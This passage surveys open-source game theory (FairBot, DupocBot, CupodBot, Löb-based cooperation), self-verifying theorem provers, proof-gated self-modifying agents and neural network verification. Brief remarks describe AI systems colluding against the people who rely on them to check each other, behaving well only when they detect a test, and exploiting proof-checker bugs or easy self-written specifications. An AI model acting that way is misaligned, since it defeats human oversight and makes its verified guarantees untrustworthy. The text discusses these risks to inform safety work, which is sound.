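FairBot's search may never end, so nobody could run it as written. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, looks only for proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. However, a proof about what a k-character search will find might need more than k characters.

Critch's *parametric bounded Löb theorem* shows that this is not a problem when k is large. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every k,

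if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two copies of FairBotₖ, p(k) is the statement "they cooperate" and f(k) = k.

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to confirm one of its own proofs. Suppose that whenever a claim has a proof of n characters, the system can prove in at most E(n) characters that such a proof exists. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical provers, in which case f only has to outgrow log k.

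The logarithm comes from writing down k. The proof is one general argument of fixed length that covers every large k, so it doesn't have to go through the search step by step. Applying it to a particular k adds a few lines that mention k, which takes about log₂ k digits to write in binary. For a budget of a billion characters, that is only 30 digits. As the budget grows, the proof soon fits within it.

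Critch also proves that two programs with different code and different budgets cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each program is guaranteed to cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the other will. The limit on the proof's length includes some extra allowance for the length of the other program's code.

The theorem gives no explicit threshold for k, and Levine lists finding one for two copies of FairBotₖ as an open problem. The search is also slow, since trying every text in order takes exponentially long. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reply that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. That works when the programmers have prepared for each other, but with a stranger's code the program would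 have to search for a proof.

Some researchers prefer simulation to proof. Levine describes programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result, but occasionally act without simulating so that the process ends. Suppose each program copies whatever its opponent does in the simulation, except that 5% of the time it cooperates without simulating. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations lasts 20 runs on average. The innermost run cooperates and all the others copy it. However, such a program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects.

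### When the nicer program does worse

Critch and colleagues call FairBotₖ by another name, DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Later work calls the programs DupocBot and CupodBot:

```
CupodBot(opponent):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "opponent defects against me": return D
    else: return C
```

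CupodBot seems the more cooperative of the two, because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If it can only search for proofs of at most 10 characters, it even cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short.

Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so the bounded Löb theorem applies with "they defect" as p(k). DupocBot, which defects by default, cooperates with its copy. Critch and colleagues conclude that an organisation about to open its records to another should first change its policy from CupodBot's to DupocBot's.

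Researchers conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two programs meet, but they could not prove it. Each program is the other with C (cooperate) and D (defect) exchanged, which suggests that they should act in opposite ways. But the proof system might not treat the two letters alike. A claim about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the matching claim about defection, so one program's proof search could succeed while the other's failed.

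Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for a system that is symmetric by design. It is PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So a claim has a proof within the budget exactly when the exchanged claim does.
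2. Exchanging C and D in both programs therefore reverses both of their moves.
3. But the exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so it leaves us with the same match. CupodBot's move must be the opposite of DupocBot's.
4. If DupocBot cooperated, CupodBot would defect. That is impossible, because DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, and the system is sound.

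So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget. With the payoffs in the table, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which describes a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The paper gives as an easy exercise that this program cooperates with one that always cooperates, but with a large enough budget, the program defects against every opponent. As with the agent that took the five-dollar bill, a proof of the quoted sentence would make it true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists.

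### Checking the games in Lean

Errors like this are a good reason to have a machine check the proofs. Duclaux and colleagues formalized their theory in Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines with about 11,000 theorems. Language-model agents wrote most of the code over about two months. Readers have to trust only Lean, ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean, and an existing library of mathematical logic.

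About 96,000 of the lines go into proving that the system can confirm its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate at large budgets. Except when the budget k is very small, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is smaller than k only once k passes about 3 × 10³², so this bound alone cannot guarantee cooperation at any budget a computer could search. The budget actually needed may be far lower.

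The library covers 12 programs, which form 78 pairs if we count each program's match with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove that another's search will fail. For example, one program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove that the other program does, which requires a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols finds nothing.

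This is a bounded version of the consistency problem. For any fixed n, PA can prove that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about n symbols. If DupocBot's proof fits within its budget, proofs of about that length exist.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Few real agents can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each program a *belief* about its opponent, a list of possible programs with a probability for each. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the program's information removes, from 0 (no information) to 1 (exact identification).

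The experiment used eight programs. At caution 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when transparency was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In simulations where the more successful programs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation from 0.48 upwards. At caution 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 if the information concerned how the opponent behaves and 0.07 if it concerned how the opponent's code is written. At caution 1, full cooperation required complete transparency.

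Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The thresholds depend on the eight programs and on how the unresolved matches turn out. If those matches have the opposite outcomes, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clear threshold. More generally, AI systems that can inspect one another may also find it easier to collude against the people who rely on them to check each other.

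### What language models do with readable strategies

Early attempts to play such games with arbitrary programs went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts that the top three programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code, and researchers have begun to test how they use it.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand source code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, was right 88.0% of the time when they removed comments and class names, and 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. That is impressive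 for a 2025 model, but a reader with 88% accuracy will sometimes mistake a defector for a cooperator, which DupocBot never does.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could inspect the opponent's current code while it ran. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

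The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other. From the second stage on, a judge model classified only 9.9% of their new programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. But in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents mostly settled on simple rules such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and does not need to read code.

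Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. They also used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two points. The pure payoff maximisers took over in that game. So being able to read code did not reliably lead these agents to cooperate.

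Glass has players write their strategies in English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy implied. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. "Share if and only if the recipient would share with me" came first with 59.1 points, while "always share" got 48.1 and "always take" came last with 40.4. When Glass had two other models judge the same 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 97.5% and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%.

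When the winning strategy meets its own copy, the two could both share or both take without breaking the rule, as with FairBot, and the text does not settle which will happen. The language model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategy. For two DupocBots, Löb's theorem rules out mutual taking. A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however its author phrases it, but it does not guarantee that two copies will share.

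Partial information can also affect language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals that they are similar can lead models to cooperate with each other.

### Why the theorems do not yet cover trained networks

The weights of a neural network are also a text that another program could read. But DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large trained network, including today's most capable AI systems. DupocBot would therefore defect against such a network even if the network was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues consider the proof requirement a strength because it encourages people to build programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

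A network could instead write a small program to act for it, as the Kimi-K2 agents did. A proof about that program would cover the program's moves, but not anything the network does by other means. The other side would also have to confirm that the program it reads is the one that runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not attempt such proofs, and they leave open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked safety requirements.

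Testing a network's behaviour is a weaker substitute for reading it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as it would with no transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Tests therefore support cooperation only if the network cannot tell them from real encounters, since otherwise it could cooperate when tested and defect when not.

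## Which real systems have verified themselves, and what did they assume?

An agent that acts on proofs about a successor or another program depends on its proof checker. Checkers are programs too, and some have had serious bugs. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes a case where a theorem prover was announced to have solved an open problem, but the proof relied on a bug in the prover. An agent that trusted that prover would have acted on the invalid proof.

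We can verify a proof checker, but then we need another checker for that proof. Since this has to stop somewhere, engineers try to shrink the *trusted base*, the parts we must assume are correct because nobody has proved them. *Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) divides it into formal models that may not match reality (such as a description of a processor), components that the proof only makes assumptions about (such as an operating system), and the tools that check the proof.

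### How HOL Light checked its own kernel

HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), a formal system whose statements can be about functions and sets as well as numbers. Only its 400-line kernel can create theorems, so bugs in the rest of the program cannot produce false theorems. John Harrison set out to verify this kernel in HOL Light itself.

Gödel's second theorem prevents HOL from proving its own consistency, so Harrison proved two nearby results:

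- HOL proves that HOL *without its axiom of infinity* is consistent.
- HOL *with an extra axiom* about large sets proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that a certain basic type has infinitely many members. Without it, we can give that type one member and the type of truth values two. Every type built from these is then finite; there are only four functions from truth values to truth values, for example. A single infinite set can therefore hold every type, and full HOL has infinite sets. With the axiom, the types include the numbers, the sets of numbers, the sets of those sets and so on, and HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold them all. Harrison's extra axiom states that there is one. This is a mild assumption, since standard set theory proves that such sets exist.

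The result without infinity is still useful, because almost all bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables. HOL treats two variables with the same name but different types as different variables. For example, a function can take a truth value x, ignore it, and return another variable that is also called x but has an unspecified type. HOL can prove that this function gives the same result for true and for false. If the unspecified type is then set to the type of truth values and the kernel fails to rename one of the variables, the function returns its input, and the theorem becomes "true = false". A bug like this causes a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so Harrison's proof would have exposed it.

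A bug in HOL Light could have made it wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed would first show up in that proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to a different prover, Isabelle, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

Harrison still had to trust several things without proof. He translated the kernel's code into logic by hand and left out its rules for making definitions. He also had to trust the programming language, OCaml, although he knew that it allowed programs at the time to change a text string after creating it, which made the kernel's protection of its formulas imperfect.

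*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later added the rules for definitions. Its main theorem is that everything derived from HOL's axioms using its rules holds in any mathematical structure where the axioms hold. The theorem does not imply that such a structure exists, so HOL can prove it without proving itself consistent.

### A prover that replaces its own checker

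Milawa, which Jared Davis built for his 2009 thesis, can replace its proof checker while it is running. Its first checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs extremely long. A user can submit a new checker that takes bigger steps, such as simplifying a whole formula at once. Milawa installs the new checker only if the current one accepts a proof that

□₁φ → □₀φ for every formula φ,

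where □₀ means "the original checker accepts some proof of φ" and □₁ means the same for the new checker. As the Milawa project's page explains, the original checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on. The last checker in the series is powerful enough to find all these proofs and write them out in a form that A can check.

Milawa is a working example of self-modification controlled by proof. Löb's theorem does not block it, because the condition for replacing a checker has a provability box on both sides. Milawa has to prove only that the new checker's proofs could be expanded into old ones, not that provable statements are true. The checker can therefore be replaced any number of times without getting weaker. However, no later checker can prove anything that the first could not have proved, given enough time. Payor's bot could not strengthen its axioms either.

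In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2014), Myreen and Davis verified the whole Milawa system in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp follows the logic, and that the machine code of their Lisp system runs the kernel correctly. Together these results show that Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. HOL4 needed no extra axiom, because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL. Myreen and Davis found two minor bugs in the kernel but could not see how to derive a false statement from either. The result still assumes that HOL4, the processor, and the formal description of the processor's instructions are correct.

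*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) applies a similar condition to a programming language in which programs can change the language's own rules. A program can change how the language applies one value to others, but a gate accepts the change only with a proof, checked by Lean, that it is a conservative extension of the original language. One accepted change lets a number multiply its arguments, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the gate, but that change must pass another gate one level up.

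### A compiler that compiles itself

We usually prove a program's source code correct but run a compiled version, and the compiler may introduce errors. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can contain a back door that appears nowhere in its source code. The compiled version detects when it is compiling the compiler's source code and inserts the back door again, reproducing its own code as a quine does.

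CakeML is a version of the programming language Standard ML with a verified compiler, which Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, in *CakeML* (2014), presented as part of an interactive system. Compiling it with an ordinary compiler would have brought that compiler into the trusted base. Kumar describes how they avoided this:

1. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program.
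2. An automatic tool translated this function into a CakeML program and proved that the two match.
3. They then evaluated the function on that program *inside HOL4*. The result was the compiler's own machine code, together with a proof of where it came from.
4. Combining these theorems shows that this particular machine code is a correct compiler.

Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the correctness of a compiler does not imply the consistency of HOL. The verification still assumed that HOL4, the processor model, and an unverified wrapper for running the code under an ordinary operating system were correct.

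The CakeML project then used its compiler to build Candle, a version of HOL Light. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes it at length. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the main theorem about Candle is that every fact the running machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers everything Harrison had to leave out, including definitions and the programming language.

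The proof about Candle was done in HOL4, which is itself unverified. Kumar and colleagues reply that HOL4 can export its proofs for other programs to check, so nobody has to trust HOL4 in particular. They also suggest having the verified prover check the proof of its own correctness. That would be good but not conclusive evidence, because a broken checker might accept a false proof about itself.

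### Rocq and Lean

Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean have richer logics and more complicated kernels. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues report in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that users had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. They wrote a new checker for most of Coq's logic and proved in Coq that the checker follows the logic's rules. Their proof assumes that every calculation the logic allows eventually finishes. Coq cannot prove this assumption, because it would imply Coq's own consistency. The new checker leaves out some features, including modules, and Rocq's everyday kernel is still a separate program.

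Lean's main proof checker, its kernel, is written in C++. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a second checker, written in Lean so that people can prove things about it. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the C++ kernel. Carneiro has begun to prove that it follows Lean's rules. He had earlier shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent if set theory stays consistent when any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals* is added. These are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory can't prove they exist.

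| System | What its developers proved | How they avoided Gödel's theorem | Main things left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, 2006 | A model of the kernel is consistent | Removed an axiom, or added one | Hand translation, OCaml, definitions |
| Milawa | The machine code prints only true theorems | Used HOL4, which has a stronger logic | HOL4, processor model |
| CakeML | The machine code is a correct compiler | Not needed | HOL4, processor model, wrapper |
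| Candle | The machine code exports only valid facts | Did not claim that the axioms have a model | HOL4, processor model |
| Rocq checker | The checker follows most of Rocq's rules | Assumed that calculations finish | The assumption, omitted features |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's rules | Consistency argument from large cardinals | The unproved parts, Lean itself |

### Higher-order logic inside itself

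Milawa's successors can never use a stronger logic, and the condition for replacing one with another concerns only which formulas they accept. An agent that wants its successor to keep a file safe, for example, must infer that the successor is safe from the fact that its safety is provable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) presents tools that make this inference in HOL4.

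They distinguish *outer HOL*, the logic in which HOL4 works, from *inner HOL*, a formal description of the same logic that HOL4 can reason about. The construction runs as follows:

1. Kumar and colleagues had already proved that anything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it, where a model is a way of giving its symbols a meaning.
2. Fallenstein and Kumar build one particular model in which each inner symbol has the same meaning as its outer counterpart. For example, the inner symbol for "add one" stands for a copy of the real function that adds one.
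3. If inner HOL proves a sentence φ, then φ is true in this model.
4. Since the symbols mean the same inside and outside, φ is simply true.

This gives the *reflection principle* □φ → φ, where □φ means that φ is provable in inner HOL. The software can produce this principle for almost any φ, even a false one, in which case the principle implies that φ has no proof in inner HOL.

This is consistent with Löb's theorem because outer HOL makes an assumption that inner HOL lacks. The model in step 2 requires a very large set, so Fallenstein and Kumar assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists. If a proof in inner HOL also uses an inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL must assume two, one larger than the other. This repeats the sequence T, T+1, T+2, with cardinals in place of added axioms, and a chain of agents that used it directly would eventually run out of cardinals.

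### Counting cardinals and updates together

*Model polymorphism* avoids running out by letting one number t count both cardinals and updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. (C(0) requires only a sufficiently large infinite set.) Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v of a program, and any versions that follow it, behave safely for t updates. Suppose the current version, v₀, is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. It installs a new version v only with a proof in inner HOL that

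for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).

We can then show that v₀ is safe:

1. Safe(0, v₀) holds by ordinary verification, since no update is involved.
2. Now assume C(t+1), and suppose v₀ installs some version v. The installation rule guarantees a proof that, for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v).
3. With t+1 cardinals available outside, we can build a model of inner HOL in which C(t) is true. What inner HOL has proved must hold there, so Safe(t, v) is true.
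4. Every version that v₀ could install is therefore safe for t updates, which makes v₀ itself safe for t+1.
5. So for every t, C(t) → Safe(t, v₀).

Line 5 is exactly what v₀ requires of its successors, so v₀ can approve another version that uses the same rule. Going from outside to inside uses up one cardinal, but the successor also has one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel out. The argument resembles parametric polymorphism, except that t now has a clear meaning. A new version can also use a different installation rule, as long as somebody can prove it safe.

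To conclude that v₀ is safe for *any* number of updates, we have to assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity that set theorists often study, would imply this. Few set theorists expect these assumptions to lead to a contradiction, and the guarantee seems much more likely to fail because of a mistake in the processor model.

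Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the reflection principle and its extension to model polymorphism. Their program for building the models took about 1,800 lines of code, plus 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. They did not build the operating system or any other program that replaces itself. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein thought researchers who studied only the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important unexpected difficulty arose because HOL lets a single definition apply to many types.

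### The Botworld robot

The next step was to put an agent in Botworld, a toy environment that Nate Soares and Fallenstein had designed at MIRI. Botworld is a grid that changes according to fixed rules and contains robots that can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. A robot's program is part of the world, so another robot or the robot itself can change it. In most formal models of agents, by contrast, the agent sits outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it.

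Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, aimed to build a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" might mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. Their *suggester-verifier* design is a proof-gated agent with a default action:

```
robot(observation, default):
    command, proof = suggester(observation, default)
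    if the verifier accepts proof that
       command is no worse than default: return command
    else: return default
```

Only the short verifier has to be correct. If the command installs a new robot of the same design, the proof has to show that anything the new verifier accepts is safe. This step uses model polymorphism.

The project had a grant of $36,750, according to the Future of Life Institute's page of the same name. By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal definition of Botworld, the suggester-verifier design, and part of a proof that the design was correct. The library for model polymorphism and Candle, on which they planned to build the verifier, were both unfinished, and no robot had replaced itself.

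Two problems had slowed Kumar and Fallenstein down. First, the robot has to run a suggester that it holds as data, and at the time nobody had a verified way for a CakeML program to run code it received while running. They worked around this by pasting the suggester's code into the robot's program. Second, the suggester's proofs have to contain a complete description of Botworld, the robot's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism, all written in inner HOL, and the time the reflection software needed grew faster than the number of definitions. They thought the robot looked possible but estimated it would take another 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

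The tools have improved since then. Candle is complete, and Sewell, Myreen and colleagues have added an operation to CakeML that compiles and runs new code while a program is running. In *svenvs* (2026), a developer called emberian used Candle for a system in which an AI must prove that each change to its own software is safe. According to emberian, the project proves that the prover's kernel can safely be replaced with an improved one that uses the same logic, but nobody has yet done this in a running system. Moving to a *stronger* logic still requires an unproved assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar's library could remove that assumption, emberian thinks, but the calculation needs too much memory and processing time.

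### From person-years to days

The best-known verified program is probably seL4, the core of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4* (2009) that its 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, compared with about two person-years to design and write the code. The original proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

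Such work now takes much less effort because of language models. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *vericoding* for having an AI write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. They also report that success rates on an older task, supplying the missing proof steps for existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

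Part of the difference between languages comes from the trusted base. Dafny passes most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the model has less to write, but users have to trust the solver and the large program that prepares questions for it. In Lean, the model has to write a complete proof, which a much smaller kernel checks. Dafny's trusted base can also be reduced. CakeML's *Publications* lists a verified compiler for Dafny from 2026.

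Most vericoding tasks are far smaller than seL4, but AI has since produced formal proofs on that scale. Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean library of Duclaux and colleagues in about two months, and it is about four-fifths as long as the seL4 proof. Formalization has also been fast in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that a Lean version was ready the day after the models found the proof.

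If Kumar and Fallenstein's estimate of four person-years of proof writing was about right, finishing the Botworld robot should now be well within reach.

### What cheap proofs leave unsolved

Bugs in checkers matter more when AI writes the proofs. A mathematician who uses a faulty checker will probably never trigger the fault, because the text that triggers it looks nothing like a sensible argument. An AI system that tries millions of texts until the checker accepts one isn't limited to sensible arguments. If the statement is false, only texts that exploit a bug can succeed. Harrison offered the reassurance that an unknown bug was unlikely to turn up in one particular proof, but this depends on nobody searching for the bug.

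Verified checkers are a good way to guard against bugs in proof checking, and so is running the same proof through several checkers written by different people. A false proof would then pass only if each checker had a bug that accepted it. Neither method helps if the logic itself is inconsistent, because every correct checker would accept a proof of the contradiction. But mathematicians have used these logics heavily for decades, and implementation bugs are much more common than inconsistencies.

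Specifications are harder to repair. They can leave out something the user wants, as the heater's did. For a familiar problem such as sorting, people know to require that the output cont ​ain the same items as the input, since otherwise a program that always returns an empty list would pass. A new program may need many such requirements that nobody has thought of. The vericoding benchmark supplies the specifications, so a high score shows only that a model can satisfy them. If the same model also writes the specification, it may choose one that is easy to meet, and the checker would not detect this.

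Mathematics is an easier case than software, partly because it is easier to check that a formal statement means what it should. The local smoothing conjecture had a precise statement long before anyone proved it, and experts can compare that statement with the version in Lean. The specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the program, and somebody has to read it to know what the proof means. The specification also doesn't cover how long operations take. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which use small differences in timing to steal secrets from ordinary processors. The seL4 proofs rely on a hardware model that leaves out this kind of timing, so they neither revealed the attacks nor ruled them out.

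Kumar and Fallenstein wrote in 2017 that proofs about AI were premature because it was still unclear what to prove. They suggested designing a system so that its safety depends on one component with a simple job, just as the security of a larger system can depend on seL4 keeping its parts separate. The heater's cap is a small example of such a component. emberian takes a similar approach and requires only that the operator can always bring the AI system back to a state called "home". The AI may rewrite its own recovery mechanism if it proves that the new one still works. It is not allowed to change the definition of "home", and no proof can establish whether that definition is the right one.

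## Can proofs reach the neural networks that AI systems are built from?

The heater's cap is ordinary code, so anyone can read it and prove things about it. Most of what current AI systems can do comes from neural networks. A simple network has short source code too:

```
network(x):
    for each layer (W, b):
        x = max(0, W·x + b)
    return x
```

Here x is a list of numbers, W is a table of numbers called *weights*, and b is another list of numbers. The last step replaces every negative result with zero. Training sets the values of W and b. Depending on those values, the program might recognise handwritten digits or advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Language models use a few more operations, but their behaviour also depends mostly on learned numbers, of which they have billions or more.

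An agent built from neural networks learns little about itself from its own code. By Kleene's theorem it can have an exact copy of its weights, but nobody knows how to turn those weights into a description of what the network will do. The executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of networks, gives an example in *Returning to ARC*. GPT-5.6 will solve most simple maths problems generated at random, but the only way to find out how many is to run it and count.

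The difficulty in verifying a neural network is finding a proof short enough to use. Rice's theorem is not the obstacle, because we could in principle check every input to a network with a fixed number of layers.

### Bounding a network layer by layer

Suppose a network with two hidden neurons sets the heater, and there is no cap. Its input x is a sensor reading between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

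h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x),

and the second layer returns

setting = 60 + 30h₁ + 30h₂.

We want to prove that the setting never exceeds 100. The simplest method works out the range of each neuron in turn:

1. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. The same is true of −x, so h₂ is also between 0 and 1.
3. The setting is therefore between 60 and 120.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit. A setting of 120 would require h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, so x would have to be both 1 and −1. The calculation includes this impossible case because it treats the two neurons as independent.

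One remedy is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into cases. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and if x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0. The setting is at most 90 in both cases, which proves the limit for every reading.

Another remedy, *linear bound propagation*, bounds each neuron by a straight line instead of a fixed number. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is never above (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add the two lines, x cancels and leaves h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. This proves that the setting is at most 90 without any splitting.

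Larger networks usually need both linear bounds and case splitting. Bounding a neuron's output with lines leaves some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. Splitting on a neuron removes its slack, but splitting on all n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a good verifier has to prove most properties with far fewer splits.

### What the best verifiers can do

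Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines these two methods on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The table shows its results on five of the problem sets.

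| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A sentence and its paraphrases get the right label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifying images (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image leave its label unchanged | 160 of 200 |
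| Classifying images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | The same, changing from one pixel to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 problems. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder because they contain more complicated operations than max(0, x). The transformers in this problem set were limited to two or three layers to make verification feasible. The set also excludes problems that a simple method could solve, so the 123 understates how well α,β-CROWN would do on randomly chosen images.

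Verifiers usually prove a modest property called *local robustness*, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a cat. For the vision transformers, this means that changing every colour value in a particular image by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label. Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look nearly the same, and it does not show that the label is right.

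The sentence problems are the closest to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then uses those numbers to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The property to be proved is that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right label. The property held in 418 cases and failed in 662. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

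The verifiers are large programs with bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results, so a proof about a borderline case may not hold on the actual machine. The organisers eventually want to require a proof with every positive answer. Users could then trust a small checker instead of the whole verifier. Such checks matter more as AI starts to write verifiers. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, and it scored 97% of the winner's points.

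Proofs do not yet cover full-size language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes one of the larger attempts, on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It tests whether a tiny change to the numbers that represent a text can alter the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word). The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the texts at the main setting. A factor of 2 reduced this to 40% but left no wrong certificates among the 450 cases tested on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These results are encouraging, but they are not proofs, because the safety factor was chosen by experiment.

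### Proofs based on how a network works

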